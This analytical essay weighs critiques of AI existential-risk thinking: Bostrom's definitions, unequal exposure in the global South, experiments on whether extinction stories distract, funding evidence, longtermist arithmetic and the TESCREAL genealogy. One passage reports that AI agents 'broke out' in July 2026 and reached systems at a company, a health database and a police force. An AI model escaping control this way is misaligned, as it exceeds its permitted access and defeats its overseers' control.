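A farmer in Malawi and the owners of an AI company would die in the same extinction, but they face very different dangers before then. Critics often say that talk of existential risk hides this difference. They may mean that the definition of existential risk leaves out the destruction of particular peoples, that stories about extinction make the public care less about the harm AI does now, or that such stories divert money and legislation from addressing that harm. Readers can check the first claim against Bostrom's definition. Testing the second requires experiments, and testing the third requires examining budgets and laws.

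### A people destroyed while the species recovers

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that past disasters were "mere ripples" because they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness" and haven't determined the long-term fate of the species.

The first reason is that almost any death toll looks small next to the something like 100 billion people who have ever lived. The Second World War killed perhaps 75 million people, less than a tenth of one percent of that total. Bostrom may have seen this problem, because in a 2006 version on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he kept the image of ripples but justified it only by the long-term fate of the species.

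That second reason is sound if "fate" means survival, but weaker if it means the direction history takes. The conquest of the Americas destroyed whole nations and helped determine which languages, religions and governments would dominate the centuries when people invented computers. On Bostrom's later definition, humanity's potential includes "desirable" development, and it is hard to be confident that the conquest had no lasting effect on that, for better or worse.

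The other remark that offends people comes from Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*. He imagines a disaster that causes civilisation to collapse everywhere but leaves survivors who can rebuild, and calls it "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", a tasteless pun on Neil Armstrong's words on the moon. But in the next sentence he puts quotation marks around "mere" when he writes of mere collapse, and adds that perhaps people should regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Quoting the pun alone leaves out this qualification, which changes the pun's meaning.

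Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, the literary scholars who wrote *Calamity Theory*, argue in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, that the founding definition of existential risk leaves out past genocides and the famines of the British Empire. They say the people who use it often sound dismissive about both. They also find it strangely unhistorical to let an imagined extinction in the far future decide how much the colonial genocides mattered. They are criticizing the early philosophical model, and they acknowledge that many researchers who now work under the same label do ordinary policy analysis of future threats.

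Schuster and Woods (2021) go further in the book's chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, writing that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering", such as colonialism and racism. The "only" is too strong, because astronomers who track asteroids reduce the risk of extinction without confronting anyone's suffering. The chapter also draws on Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom's real aim is to preserve intelligence, so that its loss would count as extinction "and not 'merely' as genocide". That may be a fair reading of his wider philosophy, but it doesn't explain why he calls some disasters ripples. His examples include both world wars, the Black Death and the Chernobyl accident, and he plays them all down for the same reason, that the species carried on.

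A hypothetical case makes the dispute easier to judge. Suppose a government uses autonomous weapons to kill all two million members of a people with its own language and religion. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so the total is back to its former level in under two weeks. On Bostrom's grid, the killing is local and terminal. Greaves's formula, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes most of the expected value of the future, gives the same answer in numbers. If the future is worth 100 and every living person contributes equally to it, the loss is

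100 × 2 million / 8 billion = 0.025

whereas an existential catastrophe would need a loss of at least 50. If the killers' descendants then settle the empty land, the long-run total may not fall at all.

Defenders of the definition can reply that setting a threshold of scale doesn't imply that the victims of smaller catastrophes matter less. Epidemiologists call a disease that kills everyone in one village an outbreak rather than a pandemic, and nobody thinks this shows contempt for the village. Bostrom's scheme supports this reply better than his phrasing does. He counts a harm as "terminal", whether it befalls one person, a people or all humankind, if the victims die or suffer irreversible damage that destroys most of their "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". The killing in the example is therefore as terminal for the people it destroys as an existential catastrophe would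 be for everyone. Kerry Mackereth, who co-hosts the podcast, wants historians' knowledge of imperial famine to count as knowledge of an existential risk to the groups who went through it. Bostrom's definition of "terminal" already covers any famine that destroyed a group, though he doesn't call such a famine existential.

The reply works if people use the threshold only to classify disasters. It is weaker if they also use the threshold to set priorities, as the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggests. A funder who compared totals would value saving the two million no more than lowering the probability of extinction by one in 4,000, because each would save an expected 0.025 percent of the world's population. This comparison particularly disadvantages small peoples. Even the complete destruction of a group of two million would fall far short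 of the threshold, while the loss of everyone in India or China would at least be a substantial share of the total.

Bostrom openly excludes genocide from his definition of existential risk, but a reader who treats the categories in his grid of risks as a ranking will give very little priority to protecting small peoples.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, that AI may already be creating "existential-level hazards" for people in poorer, formerly colonised countries. They think most writers on existential risk picture a single catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a hostile superintelligence, and so consider only the hazard (what does the damage). Singh and Vale follow Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who also count exposure (who is in the way)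 and vulnerability (how badly the hazard hurts those it reaches).

Two earthquakes in early 2010 show why unequal exposure to harm matters. The earthquake in Chile released several hundred times as much energy as the one in Haiti a few weeks earlier, but the Haitian earthquake killed far more people, largely because buildings there were weaker.

The same reasoning carries over to AI. Suppose two countries each face a 10% chance that criminals use AI to shut down the power grid for a month. In the richer country, 80% of people depend on the grid, and the blackout kills one in 100,000 of them. In the poorer one, only 40% depend on it, but hospitals have no spare generators, and it kills one in 1,000. Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability gives

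- richer country: 0.1 × 0.8 × 1/100,000, or 0.8 expected deaths per million people
- poorer country: 0.1 × 0.4 × 1/1,000, or 40 expected deaths per million people

The poorer country is less exposed and faces the same attack, but its expected death rate is fifty times higher. An analyst who studied only the probability of the attack would judge the two countries' risks equal.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a hostile superintelligence kills everyone, so comparing different groups' exposure to harm adds nothing. The comparison matters for any AI disaster that some people would survive, including the weapons and cyberattacks covered in company safety frameworks.

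Singh and Vale's examples are military, economic and environmental. The military example is autonomous weapons, which companies and armies in rich countries develop and use mostly in poorer ones. Singh and Vale mention Israeli and American operations in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa, and a United Nations report on Libya that described weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability in attacks on retreating forces and supply convoys. The military example is the most serious, although part of the evidence on civilian deaths concerns drones with human pilots, which would have killed people without any AI.

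Singh and Vale's economic example is the call-centre industry in the Philippines. According to press reports they cite, bots handled less than 10% of the work before the Covid pandemic, almost 25% by early 2021 and perhaps 35% by the end of that year. Cheap robots might also lead manufacturers to move factories back to rich countries. They argue that losing a job can threaten survival where the state offers little support to people out of work. Their environmental example is the production and disposal of AI hardware. Poorer countries supply many of the raw materials and receive much of the electronic waste, while the agencies that should protect their people and land lack money.

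These examples support the claim that exposure is unequal, but not the further claim that the risks are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the existential-risk literature. A Filipino family that loses its only wage is in serious trouble, but the Filipino people are not at risk of disappearing. Even Bostrom's standard for a single people requires annihilation or irreversible ruin, so to meet it Singh and Vale would need a case in which AI had done much worse harm than they describe.

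They make a cleverer argument using another of Bostrom's categories, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They think this category should include a future in which humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence, or even built a friendly one, in a way that caused ecological collapse and mass misery in poor countries. It probably should, if nobody could ever repair the damage. But governments could fix electronic waste and unemployment and mostly choose not to, so these problems support a different and arguably more damning criticism.

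The essay closes by warning that "far-off AI apocalypses" distract from these hazards. That view was common in 2021, but "far-off" is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026 and Christiano estimated a 10% chance of a takeover within a year. None of the known incidents came close to ending humanity, and Christiano could be very wrong, but critics can no longer treat loss of control as a problem for later generations.

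This means Singh and Vale can no longer easily argue that present and certain harms should come before remote and speculative ones. Their account of who gets hurt doesn't depend on when a superintelligence arrives, but the first incidents don't fit it very well. The agents reached a technology company, an Australian health database and the Philadelphia police, all in rich countries, perhaps because so many of the valuable connected systems are there. Vulnerability may matter more later, if similar agents get into hospitals or banks in countries with few security engineers.

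### Whether extinction stories distract people

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought "fearmongering" about extinction got in the way of serious discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark and Hinton, who both ranked the danger to humanity above bias and other present harms. An interviewer asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and he turned to extinction, which he called "not something in the very distant future". *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks that Gebru described in her paper on large language models, and he turned to the prospect of machines replacing people. Both answers moved the conversation away from present harms, which is distraction on a small scale, but the interviews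 can't show what the audience went on to think.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied the question in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

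Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how much the average rating changed among people who read the extinction headlines. Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
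|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harm, and in February they raised it. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

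The −0.42 is the only figure that supports the critics. In May, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, and the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in June, in a larger sample. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is calculated here from the published P value and not reported by Hoes and Gilardi. A drop as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely, although a small one is possible.

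The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts readers from present harms. They are weaker evidence about attention over months or years, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Participants also didn't have to prioritize when rating dangers. They could give every danger a nine, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited sitting days. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes in the first two studies, which is closer to a forced choice, but they focus on the ratings in their article.

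The participants lived in the United States and Britain, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The results therefore don't show how people in Manila or Nairobi react to extinction stories, or whether Black and white Americans react differently.

Extinction seems to be a poor way of holding the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they conclude that campaigns centred on extinction have not done so. People avoid thinking about death, and they find nothing about their own lives in the story.

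Critics who want campaigners to drop extinction and talk about present harm face a difficulty, because the messages that work are about harm close to the listener. An American who starts worrying about her own job has no particular reason to think about a call-centre worker in the Philippines, still less about a boy who takes apart old computers in Ghana. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South. Misinformation campaigns, for example, were already doing damage in Kenya before large language models arrived.

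### Whether money and laws followed

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Institutions could neglect present harm even if every voter cared about it. Silva and Oduro believe this has happened, and that the AI safety field has used political and financial influence to shift governments' focus.

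Evidence that one cause is growing doesn't show that it draws resources away from another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument in steps and finds gaps between them. One version starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment in AI, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone stopped working on bias. The paper gives more weight to the behaviour of executives, since those who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well divert attention from present harm. But they could do that without mentioning extinction, and companies also show plenty of concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands.

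The extinction warnings of spring 2023 don't seem to have drawn grants away from work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Over the same period, Ford's annual support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public, with an emphasis on present harms.

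These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, and those that support civil rights groups were always the least likely to switch to funding work on extinction risk. Work on present harms might also have attracted more money if nobody had warned about superintelligence. And safety funding could have grown faster, leaving campaigners against bias with more money but a smaller share of the total.

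Research effort shows a similar pattern. In Silva and Oduro's own count of conference papers, the share on safety grew quickly while the share on ethics stayed roughly level. If safety had been taking researchers from ethics, the ethics share should have fallen. Safety's gain seems to have come mostly from the share on other machine learning topics, although again the ethics share might have grown if the safety share hadn't.

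The record on policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023 at the height of the extinction debate, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost certainly not because he was worried about extinction. In Britain, three of the four discussions of risk at the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to harms such as bias. That division of work is reasonable if those processes are adequate, but the summit brought extinction to the attention of heads of government and left discrimination mainly to others. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse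 must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, so at least some British legislators agreed with the critics.

On this evidence, it is overconfident to say either that extinction warnings have taken money from work on present harms or that the two never compete. A regulator with twenty staff can't examine everything, so it has to choose which harm to examine first. The companies' safety frameworks reflect such a choice, but the lack of a threshold for discrimination in most of them shows only that the companies neglected this harm. To show that extinction warnings diverted them from it, a critic would have to find a company that had planned such a threshold and dropped it to work on something else.

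### Present harms that add up

Kasirzadeh, who worked with Gyevnár to compare the safety and ethics literatures, suggests a way to join the two concerns in her paper *Two types of AI existential risk*. A "decisive" risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk builds up from many smaller disruptions. For example, AI-generated lies weaken trust in elections, automation cuts tax revenue, and surveillance silences critics. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

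*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly treats the social and political effects of existing AI as "risk factors", which can make other existential risks more likely or worse even if no AI system ever turns against people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a war or pandemic leading to permanent collapse is 1 in 1,000 per decade, and that distrust and misinformation caused by present-day AI raise it to 3 in 1,000. AI would then have added 2 in 1,000 to existential risk per decade, even without superintelligence. The paper describes itself as only a first step and leaves actual estimates to later research.

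The idea fits the views of Singh and Vale, who also argue that social and cultural factors can combine into an existential risk. It gives safety researchers a reason, in their own terms, to care about elections in Kenya or unemployment in Manila. It also makes the timing of superintelligence less important, since the damage can build up whether or not superintelligence arrives.

But many local harms have no path by which they could accumulate into worldwide collapse. AI-driven propaganda that inflamed a crisis between India and Pakistan might cause harm well beyond both countries. An algorithm that sends fewer Black patients to specialists could go on harming them for decades without making any government less stable. Harm to people with little power is especially likely to lack a path to collapse, because their suffering disrupts so little that powerful people depend on.

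The 2022 paper partly guards against this by counting existential effects "over and above the harms they are inflicting on present society", so the patients still matter for their own sake. A funder who cared only about existential risk would not count those present harms separately. The people of two million in the earlier example could die out without making any other society more likely to collapse, and their deaths would then add nothing to the total under an accumulative account.

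## Whose flourishing counts as humanity's potential

A funder who cares only about existential risk will value a small people's survival for whatever it adds to "humanity's potential". The philosophers who brought that phrase into use meant something more specific than all the good things that people might still do, which is probably how most readers understand it. A person would need some unusual ideals to want everything those philosophers had in mind.

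Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp explain that he hopes technology will go on to protect people from death, expand their minds and deepen their pleasures until they become posthuman. He writes that permanently ruling out such a change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". The posthumans would also leave Earth. *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman's (2023) critical history of these ideas, quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10^29 human lives. Most of these people would be software, because computers could support far more people than planets could.

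Cremer and Kemp point out that purpose, virtue, love and justice have no central place in this future. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once shared the outlook and now campaigns against it, complains in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023) that its supporters rarely consider what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want. Bostrom could answer that his future has room for them, because he defines the catastrophe as closing off the posthuman option for everyone. A world in which some people upload their minds while others go on farming would keep that option open. But if everyone on Earth freely chose to go on farming for ever, his definition would count their choice as a catastrophe.

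### What future people add to the sum

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or in its strong form usually the decisive one. Longtermists often argue for it with arithmetic. Bostrom's cautious version from 2013 leaves out space and software. Suppose that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and that each of them lives for a century. The number of future lives is then

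10^9 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^16

One millionth of one percentage point is 10^−8. Lowering the risk of extinction by that much would save, on average,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or 100 million.

Now leave out everyone who is not yet born. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the same tiny reduction saves 82 of them, about as many as die in a bad train crash. A reduction of one whole percentage point saves

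0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives

which is more than the Second World War killed. Nobody has to care about posthumans, or about anyone unborn, to think that worth a great deal of effort. Future people are needed only to make minute reductions look important.

Whether future people count can change where money should go. The longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue, as *Philosophy Against the Present* reports, that $100 spent on AI risk could do as much good as saving a trillion lives. They assume 10^24 future lives, so a billion dollars would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe is extinction and only living people count, that billion dollars would save 82,000 lives, at about $12,000 each. Bednets against malaria save a life for roughly half as much, so on these figures a donor should fund bednets instead.

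But Ord puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. Assume again that everyone would die, and that a billion dollars could remove a hundredth of that risk. That spending would save an expected 8.2 million living people, at about $120 each. Someone who ignores future people can therefore still prioritize AI risk, if the danger is large and money can reduce it.

Several familiar objections apply only to the first sum. One is that never existing may harm nobody, and another is that software may feel nothing. Two more are distaste for Bostrom's utopia and the problem of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but a big enough reward outweighs any small probability, so the victim should apparently hand over the wallet.

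Bostrom's larger sums work in the same way. He gives a 1% chance to a future with 10^54 years of digital life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. He concludes that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10^20). His figures give 10^30, which is ten billion times more. If an error that large makes no difference to his argument, the argument can't depend much on the exact numbers.

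Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists inflate the value of reducing risk, partly because they neglect the dangers that remain afterwards. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it can expect about nine more. At a billion lives per century, that makes 9 billion future lives, instead of the 10^16 there would be if humanity lasted a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is then worth 90 lives instead of 100 million. Longtermists usually reply that the present danger is exceptional and will pass. They may be right, but lasting a billion years would require a risk of around 1 in 10 million per century, and nobody knows how to achieve that.

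Both calculations are open to other doubts. If AI could not kill everyone, or if the money does nothing to prevent that, the spending saves no lives, present or future. Neither calculation shows who should pay for reducing the risk or who has the right to impose that reduction.

### Dying out and being gone

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which people disappear, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if it were violent, but philosophers disagree about Being Extinct. Torres sorts them into three camps.

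| View | A superintelligence kills everyone | A superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves | Terrible | Not bad |
| Further loss: the absence of later people, art or knowledge is bad too | Terrible, and for longtermists mostly because of the lost future | Very bad |
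| Pro-extinctionist: an empty world is better than a peopled one | The killing is terrible, but the result is an improvement | Good |

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people, and a disaster that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two disasters was much larger than the gap between peace and the first disaster, because the survivors of the first could have countless descendants. On the equivalence view, the deaths of the last 1%, or 82 million people, are as bad as any other 82 million deaths. The longtermist position can sound chilling when put plainly. In 2013 Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote of billions of painful deaths that "this is, by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since.

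Torres holds the equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still wants people to do everything they can to prevent extinction. People are bad at feeling the size of a number like 8 billion, so they underrate how bad the deaths alone would be. The last generation might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because nobody could truthfully reassure them that humanity would go on.

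Torres remains one of longtermism's harshest critics but now takes the danger from AI more seriously. In 2023 Torres saw no plausible account of how AI could kill everyone. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though not soon, and calls for a permanent ban. This is stricter than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because they still want humanity to build superintelligence someday.

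The equivalence view has an implication that critics of empire may not want to accept. If the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths it involves, then presumably the end of a people is no worse than the deaths of its members. Whyte's account of how the Anishinaabe lost much more than lives is a further-loss argument about one people. Torres leaves some room for this argument and admits some sympathy with further-loss views.

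### A minority's values in a risk to everyone

Cremer and Kemp object that few people share the field's moral views, namely transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, so total utilitarians must be rarer still. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which received 760 responses, 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

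These figures are weaker than the argument they support. No rival theory did much better among the philosophers, so a definition built on any single moral theory would express a minority's values. The second survey covers members of a transhumanist association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would agree with them. Still, the full view requires all three positions, and it would be surprising if most people held even two.

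The lack of support matters because these values determine what counts as a danger to everyone. Cremer and Kemp's best example is technology. Researchers in the field attribute nearly all extinction risk to human activity, and most of that to new inventions. Yet Bostrom's definition rules out giving up technology as a route to safety. Without technology, he wrote, "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil". This conclusion follows from his definition, not from evidence about the world, so giving up technology is still an option for people who merely want to stay alive.

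Cremer and Kemp found that existential-risk researchers rarely considered stopping technological development. That has been less true since the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, which shows that people can fear extinction without endorsing Bostrom's utopia.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of catastrophe from its ethics, which would divide the subject into four fields. Scientists would study what could cause extinction and, separately, what could cause lesser global catastrophes. Philosophers would study whether and why the end of humanity would be bad ("extinction ethics") and, separately, which kinds of society are worth having ("existential ethics"). Assemblies of ordinary citizens would discuss policies before anyone adopted them. Cremer and Kemp expect some overlap between the fields, but the division would prevent at least one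 common mistake. Journalists often report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive but lose their potential.

### Leaving the choice to later generations

Longtermists can avoid defending any particular utopia. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that civilisation should put survival first, because survivors can solve the other problems later. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. The argument is sound about extinction, but "we" will not all get the chance to solve problems later, because some people will die this year of causes such as malaria.

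Ord develops the same idea into a plan in which humanity should first reach "existential security", a state where the risks are low and stay low, and only then begin the "Long Reflection", a long public conversation about its potential. If the plan works, nobody alive today has to impose a vision on future generations.

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord is not completely neutral, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* is full of enthusiasm for space and enhanced humans. They add that he counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe without explaining why people who value freedom or equality should agree. They also object to the order of his plan, because people need some idea of their potential before they can tell what threatens it. Ord can answer this last objection for extinction, as Cremer and Kemp concede, because extinction ends every possible future, good or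 bad. He has more difficulty answering it for outcomes that some people would welcome.

Ord warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology corrupts people's choices so badly that they, for example, "completely renounce further technological progress". Suppose that humanity reflected for 500 years and then decided to invent nothing more. Ord would presumably want to know whether people had reasoned freely or had fallen for an ideology. That is a reasonable question, but somebody would have to judge the answer, and a judge who already regarded renunciation as a symptom of corruption could never accept that the decision was free. Humanity's choice would then not be open, because staying as we are would be ruled out in advance.

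### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Timnit Gebru and Torres added a history to the criticism of this utopia in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. They argue that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all or most of the mental work people do, because of a set of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The name is short for transhumanism, Extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), Rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

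Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists in Britain and America wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, proposed the term "transhumanism" in 1957, and *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes his view that the search for a eugenic policy was "not only an urgent but an inspiring task". From the late 1980s the Extropians built a movement around the idea, replacing selective breeding with biotechnology and computers. Gebru and Torres treat this as part of a second wave of eugenics. Silva and Oduro summarise Gebru and Torres's paper as arguing that the later movements kept the first wave's ideas about IQ and share with Christianity a belief that either paradise or apocalypse is coming. On this account, fear of apocalypse drives their members to build superintelligence before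 anyone else does.

Gleiberman cites a document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues in 2002 that they would win more support if they concentrated on safety and fairness and gave up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". Gleiberman concludes that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. The document is good evidence that some transhumanists thought carefully about how to present their cause, but weak evidence about the people who later gave money for bednets. Hughes may also have written sincerely about fairness.

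A genealogy can establish who knew whom, who paid for what and which ideas one group took from another. It can also suggest what to look for, such as a habit of ranking people by intelligence. But as with Wynter's history, an idea's origin does not determine how people use it now, and it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this, since they recognise, according to a summary by Globaia, that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies. Another important difference is that eugenicists had people sterilised by force, whereas transhumanists today mostly defend enhancement as a free choice.

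In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan describes the bundle as loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. The doubt is reasonable, because Torres applies the label both to Sam Altman, who is trying to build AGI, and to Yudkowsky, who is trying to stop him. Torres can answer that the two men want a similar future and disagree about how to reach it safely. But then the shared ideology does not explain their positions on what matters most to everyone else, whether to go ahead with building AGI.

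*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) is milder. It distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, and places the TESCREAL ideas in one conception, with its own view of AGI's place in history. It argues that critics can reject that conception and develop a better one, but should also acknowledge good faith where they find it and leave the people they criticise a way to reconcile.

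### Bostrom and Beckstead in their own words

Longtermists' own writings are better evidence than their intellectual ancestry. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people have more children. He listed this among the risks, though he thought the process too slow to matter before technology overtook it. Yudkowsky, in a conversation that Torres quotes, wondered "whether it’s ethical for humans to have human children" once they could have transhuman ones, and compared an unenhanced child to a disabled one. Readers can object to how these remarks rank kinds of people without knowing about Huxley.

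An email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student, is much worse. In discussing whether to state offensive opinions bluntly, he gave the example that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he believed it. He added that he did not dislike Black people or want anyone to treat them badly, and he used a racial slur to show how others would hear him.

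On 9 January 2023 he published an apology. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. The philosopher Alice Crary thinks the apology was itself racist. Anyone who wanted him to withdraw the claim as well as the language had reason to be dissatisfied.

The email bears on who should have the authority to define humanity's potential, though not on how many people an extinction would kill. Few people have done more than Bostrom to define that potential, and greater intelligence is central to his idea of it. Black readers have good grounds for not wanting him to define it on their behalf.

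Critics also often cite a passage in Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, about the "ripple effects" of saving a life, meaning its consequences for later generations. Beckstead thought these effects would be larger for a life saved in a rich country, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He therefore found it plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

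Saving a life in a rich country often costs a hundred times as much as in a poor one, so other things are almost never equal. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), reports that Beckstead later added a note to the thesis denying that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. She replies that he has not given up the thesis's reasoning.

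She is right about that, but Beckstead's reasoning deserves more attention than his character. He could reach his conclusion without thinking less of poor people, using only the premise that consequences for the far future matter most and a claim about productivity. Anyone who accepts that premise has to ask how useful a person will be to future generations before deciding how important it is to save that person. People made poor by conquest or bad government will tend to rank low on this measure, so a past injustice becomes a reason to help them less. The claim about productivity is open to dispute, however. Singer argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else.

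### Crary's two criticisms

In 2023, Crary objected mainly to the method of longtermists and effective altruists, who try to judge the world from no particular standpoint, adding up well-being wherever it occurs. She argues that they cannot see injustice this way, because recognising it requires knowing a group's history and what holds the group back now. Suppose two villages are equally poor, one because its soil is thin and the other because a mining company took its land. The two villages would score the same in a count of well-being, although only the second has a claim against the company.

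Some effective altruists reply that they can count the good that protest movements do. The second village's campaign would then count, but only as a means to well-being, so it would lose its claim to the money if the money could do more good elsewhere. Crary's objection is therefore serious when the question is whom to help, but it has less force when the danger would kill the people of both villages and the company's shareholders.

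Her example of the damage is climate change, which Ord and MacAskill rank below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. The people climate change is already killing and displacing are disproportionately Indigenous or racialised, so she thinks the ranking gives longtermism a "racist strain", whatever its proponents intend. The ranking does follow if the question is which danger is most likely to end humanity. A reader who counts only living people could also rank AI higher, but would have to think an AI catastrophe had a substantial probability and weigh it against deaths happening now.

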